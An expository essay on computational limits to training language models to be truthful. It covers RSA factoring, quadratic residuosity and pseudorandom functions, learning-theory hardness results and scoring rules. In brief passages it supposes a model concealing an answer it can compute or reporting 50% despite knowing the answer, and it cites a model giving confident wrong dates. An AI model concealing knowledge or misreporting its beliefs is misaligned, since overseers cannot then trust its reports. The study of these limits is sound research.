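# Limits on training models to be truthful about facts that are hard to compute

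## Truth, honesty and the limits of efficient computation

Truthfulness training tries to make an AI model, usually a language model, give true answers. In most such training, people or programs grade the model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to raise the grades. Bad grading is the obvious way for this to fail, but the theory of computation points to a limit that remains even with perfect grading. Some questions have a definite answer that no known procedure can find in a practical amount of time, even given correct answers to millions of similar questions.

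It is hard to compute which digits the two prime factors of RSA-2048 end in. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, one of a series of products of two secret primes that RSA Laboratories published from 1991 as a challenge to codebreakers. (Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, describes how one of these numbers was factored in September 2026.) RSA-2048 ends in 7, and large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so its factors must end either in 1 and 7 or in 3 and 9.

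One of those answers is true, but nobody knows which. If the primes are *p* and *q*, the question is whether 5 divides (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). The only known way to find out is to factor the number, and some cryptographic protocols depend on outsiders being unable to tell.

The computing time needed to do that is easy to estimate. Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, set the public factoring record on September 19, 2026, with help from the company's model Claude. He factored RSA-896, a 270-digit number, and published its two prime factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). Both factors end in 9, which was as obscure the day before as the last digits of RSA-2048's factors are now. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year), according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). By the extrapolation on the monitoring site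 *Is RSA broken?* (2026), RSA-2048 is some 35 billion times harder for the same method, so factoring it would take about a trillion GPU-years.

### Truthful and honest answers

To say what it would mean to train a model to be truthful about RSA-2048, we need to distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is *truthful* if it is true, whatever the speaker believes, and *honest* if it reports what the speaker thinks is most likely. Someone who misreads a clock and reports the time they read is honest but not truthful. If they lie about the time and happen to name the right hour, their answer is truthful but not honest.

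Suppose a model picks "1 and 7" at random and asserts it. The answer has an even chance of being truthful, but it isn't honest, because nothing in the model's processing favors it over "3 and 9". An honest reply would give the two possibilities equal odds or say "I don't know". To be reliably truthful here, a model would have to factor the number, whereas it can be honest just by reporting its own ignorance accurately.

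The definition of honesty above assumes that a model treats some claims as more likely than others. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same idea when it defines an honest AI system as one that accurately reports its beliefs about the world. The paper acknowledges that philosophers have no agreed theory of knowledge, and it represents beliefs formally, as a causal model of the environment. A looser definition is enough here. A model's belief is the probability its computation assigns to a claim, whether or not anyone outside the model can read that probability.

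### What training by feedback can reach

A language model is a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training it requires examples such as questions, a label giving the correct answer to each, and a score, usually a *loss* that falls as the model assigns more probability to the label. Facts enter this process only through the labels. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, adjusts them all slightly in that direction, and repeats with new examples.

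A trainer can easily make a billion correctly labeled examples for questions like the one about RSA-2048. The trainer picks two large primes, multiplies them, keeps the product if it ends in 7, records the last digits of the primes as the label, and shows the model only the product. The trainer cannot label RSA-2048 itself, but the hope, as in any training, is that a model that has learned the rule on some examples will apply it to others.

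Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets out the standard way of saying when such a hope is reasonable, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. There is a fixed rule *f* that gives each input *x* a label, 0 or 1. The learner sees labeled inputs drawn at random from some distribution *D* and produces a hypothesis *h*, its best guess at the rule. The error of *h* is the probability that it gets a new input wrong:

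error(*h*) = Pr[*h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)], with *x* drawn from *D*.

A successful learner brings this error below any chosen ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for any chosen δ. Its efficiency depends on how many examples it uses and how long it runs. Servedio also requires that the hypothesis itself be quick to evaluate.

That condition matters a great deal for the primes. The hypothesis "try every possible divisor until one works, then read off the last digits" has zero error and can be written in one line. But nobody can run it on a 617-digit number, so it would be useless for a learner to return it.

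In this example, a model that always tells the truth would have the lowest loss, and no change to the scoring rule would make that clearer. But gradient descent chooses only among the functions that the model's formula can express, and a model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each answer. If no function within that limit separates the two kinds of product, training cannot produce the truthful model. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, makes this point about honesty through a comparison with testing whether a number is prime. If no efficient primality test existed, a loss function that rewarded correct verdicts would not create one.

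Efficient primality tests exist. As ARC points out, though, mathematicians had a quick but flawed test for many years before they found reliable ones in the 1970s. A search can miss a good procedure that exists, so when a model's training stalls at the level of guessing, the stall alone does not show whether there is no such procedure or training failed to find it.

Servedio's survey also describes an extreme case of unlearnable data, in which a fresh coin toss decides every label. No learner could predict the next label, because there would be no rule to find. The labels for the primes follow a fixed rule, but a learner with limited time may still predict them no better than it would predict coin tosses. Theorems in computational learning theory establish this kind of failure for certain rules under cryptographic assumptions.

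### Efficient computation and its vocabulary

Computer scientists call a procedure *efficient* if its running time grows at most as a polynomial in the size of the input. Schoolbook multiplication is efficient. Doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the work, and multiplying two 309-digit primes takes about 95,000 single-digit multiplications. Factoring by trial division is not efficient, because every two digits added to a number multiply the count of candidate divisors by ten. For RSA-2048, there are around 10³⁰⁸ candidates. The best published factoring method for ordinary computers, the general number field sieve, is far faster than trial division, but its running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

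These terms describe families of questions. For RSA-2048 alone, either the program that prints "1 and 7" or the program that prints "3 and 9" gives the correct last digits of the two prime factors, and both programs are trivially fast. Hardness means that no single efficient procedure handles the whole family as the numbers grow, so a model that had memorized one answer would not be a counterexample.

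The growth rate of an algorithm's running time also doesn't determine whether the algorithm is practical on inputs of a given size. Factoring RSA-896 was feasible even though the method is inefficient in the technical sense; *Is RSA broken?* attributes the records of 2026 to faster engineering and finds no mathematical break in them. Conversely, Anthropic found a new quantum attack with a running time that grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. It targets structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind some newer encryption standards. Yet CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of those standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles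 always take exponential time. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers anything that would fit in a computer. A theorem about growth therefore establishes nothing definite about a model of a particular size answering questions of a particular length without a separate argument.

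The theory has a few more terms, and the two kinds of product can illustrate them. Let source A multiply pairs of primes that end in 1 and 7, and let source B multiply pairs that end in 3 and 9. A *distinguisher* is a procedure that tries to tell which of two sources an example came from, as when a cashier holds a banknote up to the light to see whether the mint or a forger printed it. Its *advantage* measures how differently it behaves on the two:

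advantage = | Pr[it outputs "A" on a product from A] − Pr[it outputs "A" on a product from B] |.

Blind guessing has an advantage of zero, and perfect discrimination has an advantage of one. An advantage is *negligible* if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the problem size. An advantage of 1/*n*² on *n*-digit numbers is not negligible, because averaging over about *n*⁴ examples would reveal it, which is 100 million examples at 100 digits. An advantage of 1/2ⁿ is negligible, since detecting it at 100 digits would take around 10⁶⁰ examples.

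Two sources are *computationally indistinguishable* if every efficient distinguisher has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart. If the assumption about 5 and (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) is right, A and B are computationally indistinguishable. But every number has just one factorization into primes, so no number can come from both sources, and a distinguisher with unlimited time would be right on every try.

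A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given the output for a random input, any efficient procedure has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplication of large primes is the usual candidate. A laptop can instantly multiply the primes that Weis printed, but recovering them from their product took those 30 GPU-years. A *trapdoor* is information that makes the hard direction easy. For RSA-2048, either prime is a trapdoor, because dividing the number by it gives the other. The trainer who creates the practice questions has the trapdoor to each one, so labeling them takes no extra computation, but the model sees only the products and has no trapdoor.

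Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. Factoring is believed to be hard because people have failed to find a fast method for about 350 years, by the count in computer scientist Steven Bellovin's SMBlog post *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography now in use, but they did not name the systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, reads the accompanying warning from the US National Security Agency as pointing to common elliptic curves, which rely on a different hard problem from factoring, and notes that the agency still accepts RSA as a stopgap. Bellovin concludes that AI has probably either made no progress on factoring or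 proved it hard. Both conclusions are guesses from what an official document leaves out. Still, the episode is a good reason to ask exactly which assumption any result in this area needs. A fast factoring method would undermine a theorem that needs factoring to be hard, but not one that needs only some one-way function to exist.

Factoring would also become easy if someone built a large quantum computer, because Shor's algorithm could then factor efficiently. The largest number that *Is RSA broken?* lists as factored by the algorithm on real hardware is 21.

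### Why a true answer may be missing

A model may fail to answer a question truthfully because it lacks information. Friedl and colleagues imagine a weather-reporting AI that receives temperature, rainfall and wind speed readings and is asked about sunshine, which its station does not measure. It can infer something from the other readings, but beyond that, more computing time does not help and the station needs another instrument. They compare this to the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers calculated the planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but they needed Johann Galle's telescope observation in 1846 to correct the result by a degree.

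Other questions are undecidable, which means that no procedure gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. The classic example is whether a given computer program will ever stop. Each program either stops or does not, so the question always has a true answer, and for many programs that answer is easy to find. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method works for every program. Factoring RSA-2048 is different, because trial division would eventually find the factors.

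The 617 digits of RSA-2048 determine its prime factors, but computing those factors takes too long. A faster algorithm would help, but more facts about the world would not, unless they included the trapdoor itself.

Finally, a model may be able to compute an answer that its trainer cannot check. In another example from Friedl and colleagues, a drone streams its camera picture and laser range readings to a human operator. The AI and the operator receive the same data, but the operator cannot interpret the range readings, so the AI may have much better estimates of the size and distance of nearby objects. An operator who grades the AI's answers by the camera picture will reward answers that agree with the picture, even when the AI has a more accurate estimate.

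Missing information and undecidability would limit any speaker, and they play little part in what follows. Computation limits truthfulness training in the other two situations, when an answer takes too long to compute and when a model can compute an answer that a trainer cannot check. Researchers often treat these separately. Friedl and colleagues, for instance, set aside differences in computing power and assume that every agent makes the best possible use of what it has.

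An outside observer can find it hard to tell whether a model doesn't know an answer or is concealing it. A model asked for the last digits of RSA-896's prime factors could honestly reply "I don't know" on September 18, 2026, but two days later the same reply would have been concealment if the model could read the factors on Weis's page.

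## True and false statements that no efficient learner can tell apart

There is only one question to ask about the last digits of RSA-2048's factors. With a slightly different question, any large product of two primes yields a practically endless number of statements, half of them true. Anyone can make correctly labeled examples of these statements without knowing the primes. A small example, 77 = 7 × 11, shows how.

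### Squares modulo 77

Arithmetic modulo 77 keeps only the remainder after division by 77. The number 23 is a square modulo 77 because 10² = 100, which leaves a remainder of 23, even though no whole number squared equals 23. The statement "4 is a square modulo 77" is true because 2² = 4. The statement "6 is a square modulo 77" is false, as anyone can confirm by squaring every number from 1 to 76 and never getting a remainder of 6.

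Knowing the factors makes that search unnecessary. A number that shares no factor with 77 is a square modulo 77 exactly when it is a square both modulo 7 and modulo 11. A quick test for each prime *p* is to raise the number to the power (*p* − 1)/2 and take the remainder modulo *p*. A remainder of 1 means the number is a square modulo *p*, and a remainder of *p* − 1 means it is not. The number 6 fails both tests, because 6³ = 216 leaves 6 on division by 7 and 6⁵ = 7,776 leaves 10 on division by 11. The number 4 passes both, because 4³ = 64 leaves 1 on division by 7 and 4⁵ = 1,024 leaves 1 on division by 11.

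Someone without the factors still has a partial test, called the Jacobi symbol, which is the product of the two results.

| Number | Test modulo 7 | Test modulo 11 | Jacobi symbol | Square modulo 77? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | +1 | no |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | no |

The definition uses the factors, but a procedure much like Euclid's method for finding common divisors computes the symbol without them. If the symbol is −1, the number fails exactly one of the two tests, so it cannot be a square. If the symbol is +1, the number may or may not be a square, because it could have passed both tests or failed both.

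Sixty numbers below 77 share no factor with it. Thirty have Jacobi symbol −1, and the other thirty, with symbol +1, are 15 squares and 15 non-squares modulo 77. Goldwasser and Micali (1984) point out in *Probabilistic Encryption* that this even split holds for every product of two different odd primes. Computing the symbol is easy, but it leaves anyone who doesn't know the factors with a 50% chance of guessing whether a number with symbol +1 is a square.

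### The quadratic residuosity assumption

With 77, trying every number takes a minute. With a product of two 300-digit primes, nobody knows an efficient way to separate the squares from the non-squares of symbol +1, except by obtaining the factors. The problem is an old one, which Carl Friedrich Gauss discussed in 1801. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then graduate students at Berkeley, built an encryption scheme on the assumption that it is hard. Mathematicians call squares in this arithmetic quadratic residues, hence the name *quadratic residuosity assumption*. In the form that matters here, *N* is a random product of two *k*-digit primes and *x* is a random number with Jacobi symbol +1. For every efficient procedure *A*,

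Pr[*A*(*N*, *x*) correctly answers whether *x* is a square modulo *N*] ≤ 1/2 + ε(*k*),

where ε is negligible.

Goldwasser and Micali started from a weaker assumption, that no efficient procedure answers correctly for every *x*, and proved that no efficient procedure can then do even slightly better than guessing. Their proof uses the fact that multiplying *x* by *r*², for a random *r*, gives a random number that is a square exactly when *x* is. Suppose a procedure is right 51% of the time. On average, it then answers "square" two percentage points more often for squares than for non-squares. To test a particular *x*, someone can give the procedure 50,000 of these products, each made with a new *r*, along with 50,000 numbers known to be squares, and compare how often it answers "square". Judging *x* to be a square only if the two rates roughly match will give the right answer more than 99%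 of the time.

So for a given *N*, either some efficient procedure decides nearly every case or no efficient procedure does noticeably better than random guessing. There is no large set of easier questions on which a model could do fairly well.

### Perfect labels that do not help

A trainer who doesn't know the factors can still produce any number of correctly labeled true and false statements. To make a true one, the trainer squares a random number. Squaring 5 gives "25 is a square modulo 77". To make a false one, the trainer also negates the square. Since −25 is the same as 52 modulo 77, negating 25 gives "52 is a square modulo 77".

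Negation works because of the remainders that 7 and 11 leave on division by 4. Both leave 3, which makes (*p* − 1)/2 an odd number for each of them: 3 for 7 and 5 for 11. Raising −1 to an odd power gives −1, so −1 fails both tests, and multiplying by it reverses both results. A number that passed both tests becomes one that fails both, and its Jacobi symbol stays at +1. The trainer needs to know only that both primes leave remainder 3, not what they are. (If the primes lack this property, the trainer can multiply squares by one known non-square with symbol +1. Goldwasser and Micali proved that publishing a randomly chosen number of this kind does not make the problem easier.)

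These examples are about as good as training data can be. Every label is correct, and the classes are balanced if the trainer tosses a coin to choose between true and false. Each square has exactly four square roots modulo *N*, so squaring random numbers produces every square equally often, and the examples follow the same distribution as the questions in the assumption. Generating each example takes little more computation than a multiplication.

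Now suppose that some efficient training method, given enough of these examples, yields a model that is right about 51% of fresh cases. Anyone who receives *N* and an unlabeled *x* could then do the following:

1. Make labeled examples by squaring and negating random numbers.
2. Train the model on them.
3. Ask the trained model about *x*.

Each of the three steps is efficient, so together they form an efficient procedure that beats guessing, and the assumption rules that out. The labels cannot help, because anyone attacking the problem could have generated them on their own. For the same reason, a better scoring rule cannot raise a model's accuracy above chance.

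The trainer can label 25 and 52 only because it knows how they were produced. Given 54 without that information, the trainer can't label it any more easily than the model can. (It is a non-square, because it equals −23 modulo 77 and 23 is a square.) A square root would prove that a number is a square, and the factors of the modulus would prove that it is not. Someone who knows the factors can also convince a doubter without revealing them.

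For any particular *N*, a short program that stores the two primes and runs the two tests can answer every one of these questions correctly. Even a small neural network has room for a pair of 300-digit numbers, so the model has enough capacity, and parameters that give true answers exist. The obstacle is that no efficient training method can find them from the examples.

### Rules hidden by a key

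The quadratic residue example relies on the hardness of one problem in number theory, but a more general construction needs only that some one-way function exists. A *pseudorandom function family* contains one rule, *f*ₛ, for every secret key *s* of *n* bits. Each rule maps an *n*-bit input to 0 or 1, and anyone with the key can compute it quickly. Someone without the key can submit inputs and see the outputs, but cannot efficiently distinguish the rule from a table of coin tosses.

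Oded Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to build these families in the mid-1980s. Their construction uses a *pseudorandom generator*, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that passes every efficient test of randomness. The generator stretches the key to twice its length, and the first bit of the input determines which half to keep. The same step is then applied to that half using the second input bit, and so on for each remaining bit. The output is the first bit of the final string. With 128-bit inputs, the rule assigns values to 2¹²⁸ inputs, but computing any one value takes 128 applications of the generator.

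The statement "*f*ₛ of this input is 1" is therefore true or false, and anyone with the key can label millions of examples. As Servedio recounts, Valiant observed in 1984 that no efficient learner can learn the rule. The argument uses a learner to tell *f*ₛ apart from random coin tosses. Suppose a learner trained on labels from *f*ₛ gets 60% of new inputs right. We train it on the outputs of a sealed box that contains either *f*ₛ or a table of coin tosses, then test it on 1,000 new inputs.

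If the box contains coin tosses, the training data gives no information about the new labels. The learner will get around 500 right, and it will exceed 550 in fewer than one in a thousand trials. If the box contains *f*ₛ, the learner will get around 600 right. A tester who answers "pseudorandom" whenever the score exceeds 550 will almost always be correct, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function. If the learner's advantage over guessing is smaller, the tester just needs a longer test. The argument also applies to learners that choose which inputs to have labeled, because the definition lets the tester choose inputs.

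The labeled examples contain enough information to identify the key. Each label eliminates about half of the remaining wrong keys, so for a 128-bit key, 150 labels will nearly always leave only the true one. A learner with unlimited time could try all 2¹²⁸ keys, keep the one that fits, and label every future input correctly. A practical learner doesn't have time for this search, and more data does not shorten it.

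Much of what programmers call pseudorandom does not meet this definition. A linear congruential generator, long a standard source of random numbers for simulations, multiplies the previous number by a constant, adds another constant and takes the remainder after dividing by a modulus. One with modulus 101 might produce 5, 67, 3, 43. The first two differences are 62 and −64, and 12 is the only multiplier that turns 62 into −64 modulo 101. The added constant must then be 7, so the next number is 18. The first three outputs are enough to recover the rule, so a neural network that learned to predict this generator would not contradict any cryptographic assumption.

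*Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) summarizes a theorem by Jiang and colleagues about cryptographically secure pseudorandom generators. Jiang and colleagues divide the information in a dataset into structure that an observer with limited computing time can absorb and a remainder that the observer cannot predict. They proved that a secure generator's output has almost no absorbable structure and close to the maximum amount of unpredictable information.

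### Simple rules can be hard to learn too

Pseudorandom functions could in principle be hard to learn because they are complicated. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest rules that are still hard to learn, and found them by treating an eavesdropper as a learner. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a trapdoor can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore produce any number of correctly labeled examples of decryption by encrypting messages and pairing each result with the original. If decryption were learnable from such examples, the system would not be secure.

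The squares modulo 77 fit this description. In Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, the sender encrypts a 0 as a random square and a 1 as a random non-square with Jacobi symbol +1. The trainer's labeled examples are therefore encrypted bits, each paired with the bit it encrypts.

Decryption usually takes a long chain of steps, even with the trapdoor. To test a number with hundreds of digits, for instance, a computer squares it repeatedly, and each squaring needs the result of the last. Kearns and Valiant included the results of these squarings in the question, so the learner receives *x*, *x*², *x*⁴, *x*⁸ and so on, all modulo *N*, instead of *x* alone. For *x* = 6 and *N* = 77, the list begins 6, 36, 64, 15. Anyone can compute this list from *x* and *N*, so it reveals nothing new. But the holder of the factors now only has to multiply some of the entries together. In this example, 6 × 36 gives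 the third power needed for the test modulo 7, and 6 × 64 gives the fifth power needed for the test modulo 11.

Multiplications like these need only a shallow circuit, one in which few steps have to wait for others. That let Kearns and Valiant prove hardness for several very limited kinds of rule:

- Boolean formulas of moderate size, which combine yes-or-no inputs with "and", "or" and "not"
- finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states
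- threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, which they describe as a simplified form of neural network

In each case, a learner with any noticeable edge over guessing would break a cryptographic assumption. One version of the proof assumes only that it is hard to factor products of primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. According to Servedio, Moni Naor and Omer Reingold later used the same factoring problem to build pseudorandom functions from just five layers of gates that each output the majority value of their inputs.

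Automata are much easier to learn when the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses, and Dana Angluin found an efficient algorithm for this case. A hardness result for learners that only receive random examples therefore doesn't always extend to learners that choose their own inputs, though it does for pseudorandom functions.

### Why the format of the answer matters

Some hardness results apply only to learners that must write their hypothesis in a certain form. For example, the rule "pick mushrooms that are brown and ridged, or white and smooth" joins two "and" phrases with an "or". Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved that finding a rule of this form from examples is NP-hard in general. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve them.

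Yet the difficulty disappears if the learner may use a different format. The mushroom rule is equivalent to four short conditions that must all hold: brown or white, brown or smooth, ridged or white, ridged or smooth. A learner can start with every possible such condition and cross out any that a good mushroom violates. This procedure is efficient, and the remaining conditions give accurate predictions even though the learner never finds the original two-part rule.

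A limit on one format might therefore have little relevance to neural networks, which store their rules as millions or billions of numbers. The results for quadratic residues, pseudorandom functions and Kearns and Valiant's simple rules apply to any format, as long as the hypothesis can be evaluated efficiently. They therefore cover every network architecture and every efficient training algorithm, including those not yet invented. This makes them far stronger than limits on one format, but harder to prove. Kearns and Valiant argued that, for practical purposes, the learnability of a class of rules remains open until someone finds an efficient algorithm or proves hardness for every format.

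### What the results depend on

All of these proofs rest on unproved assumptions, and for now they have to. If P equaled NP, so that every problem with quickly checkable solutions could also be solved quickly, a learner could efficiently find a small circuit that fits all of its examples. Servedio explains that this would be enough to learn any rule that a small circuit can compute. *New Perspectives on the Complexity of Computational Learning* (Xiao, 2009) relates the hardness of learning to two conjectures. If one-way functions exist, then learning is hard, and if learning is hard, then P differs from NP.

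Ideally, the hardness of learning would follow from P ≠ NP alone, which is a weaker assumption than any in cryptography. Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao found a formal obstacle to proving this by the usual methods. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) gets around it for learners that see only a few examples. In its construction, each useful example contains a complete logic puzzle and one bit of an encoded version of its solution. A learner with only a handful of examples would have to solve the puzzle, but one with a number of examples proportional to the puzzle's size can recover the solution from the encoded bits. Correct labels therefore help in this construction, whereas labels for squares modulo *N* reveal nothing useful about the factors, however many the trainer provides.

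Some of the assumptions behind hardness results are also less reliable than others. Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz proved that several well-studied kinds of rule are hard to learn, assuming a strong new conjecture about random logic puzzles. Soon afterwards, Sarah Allen, Ryan O'Donnell and David Witmer refuted the conjecture with an efficient algorithm. The proofs were still valid, but they no longer established hardness because their premise was false. Later researchers recovered many of the results from more modest conjectures.

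The results also apply to particular distributions of questions. "4 is a square modulo *N*" is true for every *N* above 4, and a model can recognize this without knowing the factors of *N*, but ordinary square numbers are so rare among 600-digit numbers that a random choice will almost never be one. Goldwasser and Micali raised the same point about earlier encryption methods, noting that a function that is hard to reverse on random inputs might be easy to reverse on English text, because text has so much structure. Kearns and Valiant's simple rules are hard to learn only on inputs that list the successive squares correctly, which random strings of bits would almost never do.

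The choice of distribution can greatly change the difficulty of learning. For rules made of several "and" phrases joined by "or", like the mushroom rule but longer, the fastest known algorithm that works for every distribution takes time exponential in roughly the cube root of the number of input variables. Servedio reports that if all inputs are equally likely, a much faster algorithm runs in only slightly more than polynomial time. Phrases that combine many conditions are almost never true in that case, so the learner can ignore them.

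Goldwasser and Micali noticed that even with a proof that every efficient attack fails on long enough keys, a user would not know how long a key to choose.

Facts that are too hard to compute can later become easy, as the factoring records of September 2026 show. The public record for the RSA challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits, or 250 digits, since 2020, until Weis raised it to 896 bits by factoring RSA-896. By the standard formula for the running time of the number field sieve, the larger number takes about seven times as much work. Before Weis published the factors, no member of the public could have done better than guess whether an unfamiliar number with Jacobi symbol +1 was a square modulo RSA-896. A laptop can now determine this in a fraction of a second, although the statements and their truth values have not changed.

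The same questions about RSA-2048 are still out of reach, though an efficient factoring algorithm would make them easy for *N* of every size.

### Are the examples contrived?

Hardly anyone wants a language model to recognize squares modulo a 617-digit number. The facts people ask about, such as which drugs interact or why a program crashes, were not designed to hide a key, and they tend to have structure that a learner can pick up gradually. With a cipher, a learner that has worked out only part of the rule does no better than one that has worked out none of it.

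Zhao develops this idea for computer code. Machine learning has made some of its steadiest progress in programming, even though one misplaced character can ruin a program, and Zhao attributes this progress to the feedback. An error message often points to a specific line, parts of programs recur in other programs, and training on existing code provides the correct continuation at every step. By this account, what a model can learn depends mainly on how much the examples reveal, and ciphers are an extreme case.

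*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that repeatedly takes a weighted vote of the latest bits in a string and appends the result as a new bit. Learning to predict the final bit from examples that show only the input and that bit is hard under cryptographic assumptions. Learning becomes efficient if the examples include all the intermediate bits, because each step is simple. According to the paper, transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are not efficiently learnable in the worst case, but in practice learning to predict the next word seems manageable when the training data contains rich and consistent reasoning.

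That remedy would not help the trainer who squares and negates. A worked solution to "is 6 a square modulo 77?" includes division by 7 and by 11, so only someone who knows the factors could write it, and a single solution would reveal them. The remedy also requires a consistency that ordinary reasoning data does not always have. Joshi and colleagues prove that learning can become hard again when two sources supply the steps, even if both always reason correctly and reach the same final answers, and each solution is labelled with its source. This happens when each source answers a different subset of the questions and no efficient learner can predict which source would answer a new one.

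The objection is a good reason to expect truthfulness training to work on many ordinary questions, but it doesn't support a general guarantee that a model trained efficiently, with enough correct labels and a sound scoring rule, will give true answers to new questions of the same type. Training on questions about squares modulo *N* meets all these conditions, and the model still does no better than chance. Any guarantee of truthful answers must therefore assume something about the questions themselves. An efficient inspection of the data cannot always confirm that assumption, because labels from a pseudorandom function look just like coin tosses.

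Encryption hides some everyday facts, such as whether an email accepts or declines an invitation. Goldwasser and Micali proved that, under their assumption, anything an eavesdropper can efficiently work out about a message from its encrypted form, the eavesdropper could also work out without it. A model that has only the encrypted email can do no better than guess from what it already knows about the sender.

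## What training rewards when the answer cannot be computed

A model that cannot distinguish squares from non-squares modulo *N* still has to output something for every training example, and the scoring rule determines which output gives the lowest loss. Under some rules the best output is 50%, which accurately reflects the model's uncertainty, but under others a confident guess does as well or better.

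### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a model reports a probability *x* that a statement is true, and let *Y* be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A scoring rule *S*(*x*, *Y*) turns each report and outcome into a loss. By the definition in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), the rule is *proper* if, for an event with probability *p*, no report has a lower expected loss than *p* itself:

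E[*S*(*p*, *Y*)] ≤ E[*S*(*x*, *Y*)] for every report *x*.

It is *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. A forecaster who believes *p* then has nothing to gain by reporting anything else.

Two strictly proper rules are common. The Brier score is the squared error, (*x* − *Y*)². The log score is −ln *x* if the statement is true and −ln(1 − *x*) if it is false. Training a language model to predict text minimizes a version of the log score. According to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

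Half of the numbers with Jacobi symbol +1 are squares modulo *N*. A model that always reports a 50% chance that the number is a square has a Brier loss of 0.5² = 0.25 on every question and a log loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The table compares this model with two that guess and one that has the trapdoor, the factors of *N*.

| Model's report | Mean Brier loss | Mean log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.25 | 0.69 |
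| 90% for an answer picked at random | 0.41 | 1.20 |
| 100% for an answer picked at random | 0.50 | infinite |
| 100% for the true answer, using the factors | 0 | 0 |

If the quadratic residuosity assumption holds, no efficient model without the factors can do noticeably better than 0.25. To see why, write the model's report as 1/2 + *e*, and let *s* be +1 for a square and −1 for a non-square. The Brier loss on a question is then

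(*e* − *s*/2)² = 1/4 − *es* + *e*².

For the mean loss to fall to 0.24, the average of *es* must be at least 0.01. A procedure that answers "square" with a probability equal to the report has a 1/2 + *es* chance of being right on each question. It would therefore be right at least 51% of the time, which the assumption rules out. By a similar calculation for the log score, a mean loss 0.02 below ln 2 would also give 51%.

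### Loss that someone else could have avoided

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, an efficient model does best by reporting its uncertainty. But the resulting loss doesn't show whether a better model was possible.

*Proper local scoring rules* (2011) splits the expected loss into two parts. The *entropy* is the loss of a forecaster who reports the true probability, and the *divergence* is the extra loss from reporting something else. For the Brier score of a yes-or-no event, the split is

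expected loss = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *x*)².

The difficulty is deciding what to use for *p*. For someone without the factors, *p* is 1/2 on every question, so the entropy is 0.25, the divergence is zero, and all of the loss is unavoidable. For someone with the factors, *p* is always 0 or 1, so the entropy is zero, the divergence is 0.25, and all of the same loss is avoidable.

Four models could each report 50% on every question for different reasons. The first predicts coin tosses, the second judges squares without the factors, the third has an easy task but its training got stuck, and the fourth has the factors but reports 50% anyway. All four have a Brier loss of exactly 0.25, so a trainer cannot distinguish them using only their reports and losses. A trainer who knows where the questions came from can rule out the coin tosses. If another model achieves a lower loss on the same questions,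 that shows some of the loss was avoidable, but the lack of such a model does little to prove that the loss was unavoidable.

If the labels are correct, the scoring rule at least rewards the last model for reporting what it can compute, because doing so would lower its loss from 0.25 to zero.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Most tests of language models ask for an answer without a probability. They typically give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess on a question about squares earns 0.5 points on average, while abstaining earns 0.

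*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best choice under binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This holds whatever the test-taker believes, because at least one answer has some chance of being right. Even a blind guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

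Grading a probability as right or wrong has the same weakness. This "zero–one" loss depends only on whether the forecast is on the correct side of 50%, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* gives it as an example of a scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper. If the true odds are even, every forecast has an expected loss of 0.5, so a model does no worse by reporting 99% than by reporting 50%.

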